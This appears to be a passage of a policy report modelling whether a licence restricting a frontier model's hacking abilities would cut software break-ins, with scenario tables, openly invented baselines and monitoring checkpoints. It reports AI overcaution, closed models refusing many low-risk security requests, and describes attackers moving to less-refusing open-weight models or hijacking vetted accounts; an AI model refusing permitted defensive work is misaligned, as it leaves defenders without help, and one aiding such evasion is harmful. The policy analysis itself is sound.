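The harm to reduce is serious break-ins through software flaws, wherever the victims are. The number of published flaws is a poor measure of this harm. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the 2026 count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, but that attackers are known to exploit only about 1.4 percent of those flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that security researchers at Cisco Talos found in October that published flaws had risen 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37 percent.

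Known exploited flaws are a better baseline. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 new ones in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than in the previous six months. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

Attackers can use one flaw against thousands of victims, so the number of flaws does not determine the number of break-ins. Nobody has counted the break-ins that depend on a strong model, so the forecast starts from invented numbers. It assumes that in a year of unrestricted access, opportunistic attackers would use the new model to cause 120 break-ins they could not have managed with older ones. Well-funded attackers would cause another 120, and defenders would use the model to prevent 240. Ordinary firms, which mostly want help with everyday programming,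 count as zero. A firm that searches its own code for flaws counts as a defender.

### Who stops, who moves and how long they wait

| Group | Share that stops | Share that moves | Months to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms | 0 to 10 percent | 90 to 100 percent | Under 1 |
| Security defenders | 10 to 40 percent | 60 to 90 percent | 4 to 8 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 50 to 90 percent | 10 to 50 percent | 4 to 8 |
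| Well-funded attackers | 0 | 100 percent | 1 to 7 |

The figures for ordinary firms have the best support. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Claude Fable 5 before the June shutdown. Its name appeared on 82.3 percent of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) while it was available and on 0.9 percent during the shutdown. Most moved to Claude Opus 4.8, and the developers opened about as many pull requests a day as before. The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that chance could explain. Merging is a weak test of quality because the developers had merged 95 percent of a sample of these requests themselves.

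Defenders cannot rely on older models in the same way. Forescout tested 50 models in 2026 and found that all could complete vulnerability research tasks and half could write working attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. But in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five other models failed to find two flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found, unless the testers gave them very revealing hints. The invented baseline counts only work like finding those two flaws, for which an older model is not enough.

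The four-month lower limit on defenders' wait comes from the measured lag of open-weight models on hacking tasks. The upper limit is the longest measured lag plus a month for installing the model. That month is a guess, and so is the share of defenders who give up, most of whom would probably be volunteers and small organisations without the hardware. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its result does not predict whether open models will match the big jumps that closed ones made in April 2026. All the waits could therefore be longer.

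For the share of opportunistic attackers who move, the forecast uses the estimate for casual users of blocked services. That estimate rests mainly on evidence from American age-verification laws, and applying it to criminals is a guess. How long these attackers wait before moving depends on when someone offers, at a low price, an open-weight model that matches the restricted ones.

Well-funded attackers almost never stop, judging by the false accounts Anthropic found. The seven-month figure is the longest measured lag of open-weight models, and the one-month figure is a guess about attackers who already have a stolen or copied model.

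### The change in harm

The displacement test applies to each group separately and counts defenders as preventing harm. A group's displacement rate for the year is the share that moves, multiplied by the fraction of the year left after the wait. In the middle case, 75 percent of defenders move after six months, so their displacement rate is 0.75 × 6/12, or 0.375. They prevent 90 break-ins instead of 240, so 150 more occur.

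The low case uses the estimates most favourable to the rule, the high case uses the least favourable, and the middle case uses the midpoint of each range. The harm ratio is 1 in all three cases.

| Break-ins in the first year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added because defenders lost the model | 96 | 150 | 192 |
| Avoided among opportunistic attackers | 116 | 102 | 80 |
| Avoided among well-funded attackers | 70 | 40 | 10 |
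| Change in total | −90 | +8 | +102 |

Under the middle estimates, the rule achieves nothing. The high case is also more believable than the low case, which assumes that defenders find a substitute after four months and well-funded attackers after seven. An open-weight release would supply both groups on the same day, so defenders could have a three-month lead only if a rival developer let them into a restricted programme.

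Whether the rule reduces or increases harm depends on how many break-ins defenders are assumed to prevent each year. The rule would reduce harm in all three cases if that number were below about 110, and increase it in all three if the number were above about 465. On the middle estimates the break-even point is 227, close to the invented figure of 240, so someone could make the rule look good or bad by changing that figure slightly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists this kind of quantity, the relative cost of turning a model into attack or protection, among six that nobody has measured.

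The harm ratio could also be above 1. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 security tasks. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to write code that demonstrates or exploits a flaw. The three open-weight models refused ten, five and zero tasks. Opportunistic attackers who switch to open-weight models like these will meet fewer refusals. If each of their uses did twice as much harm after the move, the middle case would rise from 8 extra break-ins to 26.

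Defenders would struggle with the closed models still on sale. In the same test, the five strict models completed only 38 to 72 percent of the low-risk requests they should have accepted.

### Three changes to the design

The country could let vetted defenders use the model. Suppose the office approves organisations that do 60 percent of the defensive work and gives them access after a month. In June 2026, approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, so a month is a cautious assumption. Suppose also that criminals take over some approved accounts, which shortens the well-funded attackers' wait by a month. The other defenders behave as before.

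The second change is an end date, after which the rule lapses and anyone can use the model. The third is an equivalent rule in the country where the leading open-weight developers work. The calculation assumes that this rule delays the release of a matching open-weight model past the end of the year, but makes well-funded attackers wait only three months longer, because they can still steal a model.

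| Design, middle estimates | Added through defenders | Avoided among attackers | Change in break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as drafted | 150 | 142 | +8 |
| Lapse after six months | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| Matching rule abroad | 240 | 190 | +50 |
| Verified access | 72 | 132 | −60 |
| Verified access, lapse after six months | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Verified access, matching rule abroad | 108 | 180 | −72 |

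Nearly all the benefit comes from verified access. Under the least favourable estimates, the rule with verified access still adds 9 break-ins, compared with 102 for the rule as drafted. A matching rule without verified access makes things worse, because it also closes the route excluded defenders would have used to find a substitute.

The 60 percent should measure defensive work done with the model, not licences issued, because developers who are allowed to use a model may not do so. After Fable 5 came back in July, only 26.9 percent of the pull requests in Hua's group named it, though the stricter safeguards may have put some developers off.

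The office could also license a version of the model with only its hacking abilities restricted, and give vetted defenders the full version. Ordinary firms would then lose almost nothing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends narrow controls like this rather than changes to a model's general abilities, because such changes can have unwanted side effects, but it notes that some of the narrow tools still need research.

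The six-month lapse looks bad because it gives the model back to opportunistic attackers who would never have looked for a substitute. The table omits one possible benefit of a short delay, which is that defenders can repair flaws in the meantime. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives the probability that a typical repair is in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

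probability = f ÷ (f + a) × (1 − e^(−(f + a) × T))

Here f is the yearly rate at which defenders finish repairs, a is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and T is the length of the delay in years. If a repair takes about five months on average (f = 2.5) and attackers need four months (a = 3), a six-month delay succeeds 43 percent of the time and a one-year delay only 45 percent. Cutting the average repair time to two months raises the six-month figure to 66 percent, so money for volunteer maintainers would help more than a longer delay.

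The best draft on these figures is a licence with verified access that expires after a year unless the government renews it.

### What to record before the rule starts

The office should save at least six months of data before the rule takes effect, because several of the relevant trends are already rising.

Public code is a good source of data on model use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally adds a line to each change naming the model that helped write it. Hua collected these lines through GitHub's search service and checked 200 pull requests, where the named model matched the underlying records at least 96 percent of the time. *When the Model Retires* (2026) covers applications that call a model over the internet. It matches changes in their public code to the dates when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut down old models, which shows which applications switched before the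 deadline and which switched after. OpenRouter's daily figures cover a wider range of models. None of these sources shows what attackers do.

Three organisations publish very different counts of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's count of 495 covers six months. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue gained 324 entries in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Google's researchers counted 141 in eight months (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double*) and 127 in the whole of 2025. All three counts are rising. An evaluator should choose one count before the rule starts and keep to it, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the one that suits them.

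Records of published flaws are useful mainly for seeing how much work defenders face. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), updated on 5 December, is a free tool for exploring them, but it dates each flaw by publication instead of discovery. Epoch AI concentrates on reports from 21 large organisations to avoid unreliable submissions, and warns that undisclosed flaws are missing. According to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, the US standards agency NIST cut back its work on new records on 15 April 2026, so most flaws published since March have no NIST severity score. A chart of severe flaws that crosses that date would reflect the change in record-keeping.

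Searches for VPNs can show whether residents are trying to reach unlicensed foreign models. But as *Beyond Code* (2025) points out about Italy's ChatGPT ban, such searches come from all internet users, not just developers, so they can give early warning of interest but not a displacement rate.

The office will have to collect some of the most important data itself. It should ask applicants how long they have been without an adequate model, which substitute they use and how long it takes them to install a repair after discovering a flaw. It should also log how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. These records would begin to fill the gaps that *Who Does Withholding Delay?* identifies.

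### Signs after 30, 90 and 365 days

Worldwide totals will not show the rule's effect. If the verified-access design avoided 60 break-ins and each avoided break-in kept a flaw off VulnCheck's list, the reduction would be about 6 percent of a year's new entries. The count rose by 10 percent in a single half-year. The evaluator therefore needs to compare software whose maintainers have access to the model under the licence with software whose maintainers do not. Admitted organisations will tend to be larger, so the evaluator must first check that exploitation of the two kinds of software followed similar trends before the rule.

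| Day | What to check | Sign that harm is moving |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Model names in public code, VPN searches, the queue of applications | Security projects switch to unlicensed models faster than other projects do, and most applications are undecided |
| 90 | Flaws published in the first 59 days that attackers exploited within 31 days | More than about 80 worldwide, with most of the increase in software whose maintainers lack access |
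| 365 | A full year of exploited flaws, and public tests of every new open-weight model | Exploitation has grown faster where maintainers lack access, and attackers use an open-weight match |

Day 30 is too early for the office to look for a change in break-ins. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, so most of the attacks that the rule might have affected will not yet be visible. Model use and the queue of applications change at once.

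The check at day 90 counts only flaws published by day 59, because later ones have not yet had their 31 days. At the rate of early 2026, attackers would exploit about 65 of those flaws within 31 days, and chance alone could plausibly raise the number to 80. A count above 80 would not prove that the rule caused the increase, because attackers are getting better at working backwards from published repairs, as Google's researchers told Greig, and that would raise the count even without the rule.

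By day 365 the evaluator can replace most of the guesses with measurements and repeat the calculation. The date when a public test first shows an open-weight model matching the restricted one is especially useful, because no group that can run the open-weight model has to wait past that date for the capability.

### When to change or end the rule

The office can use the two break-even points as thresholds for verified access. On the middle estimates, the rule reduces harm once vetted organisations do about 14 percent of the defensive work with the model, and on the least favourable estimates, once they do about 65 percent. If the share is below 14 percent at day 90, the office should suspend the rule for defenders and give them access on a simple declaration until it has cleared the queue. If the share is between the two thresholds, the office should keep admitting people, starting with those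 who maintain the most widely used software.

The government should end the rule early if opportunistic attackers begin using an open-weight model that matches the restricted ones, because the rule would then delay almost no one except the defenders who follow it. The existence of such a model is not enough reason to end the rule, since under the middle estimates 70 percent of opportunistic attackers never look for one.

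If there is no evidence either way at the end of the year, the rule should expire, because an office that must produce figures to keep its rule has a much stronger reason to collect them. Texas, by contrast, postponed its clinic reporting until ten years after it loosened its stem cell law.
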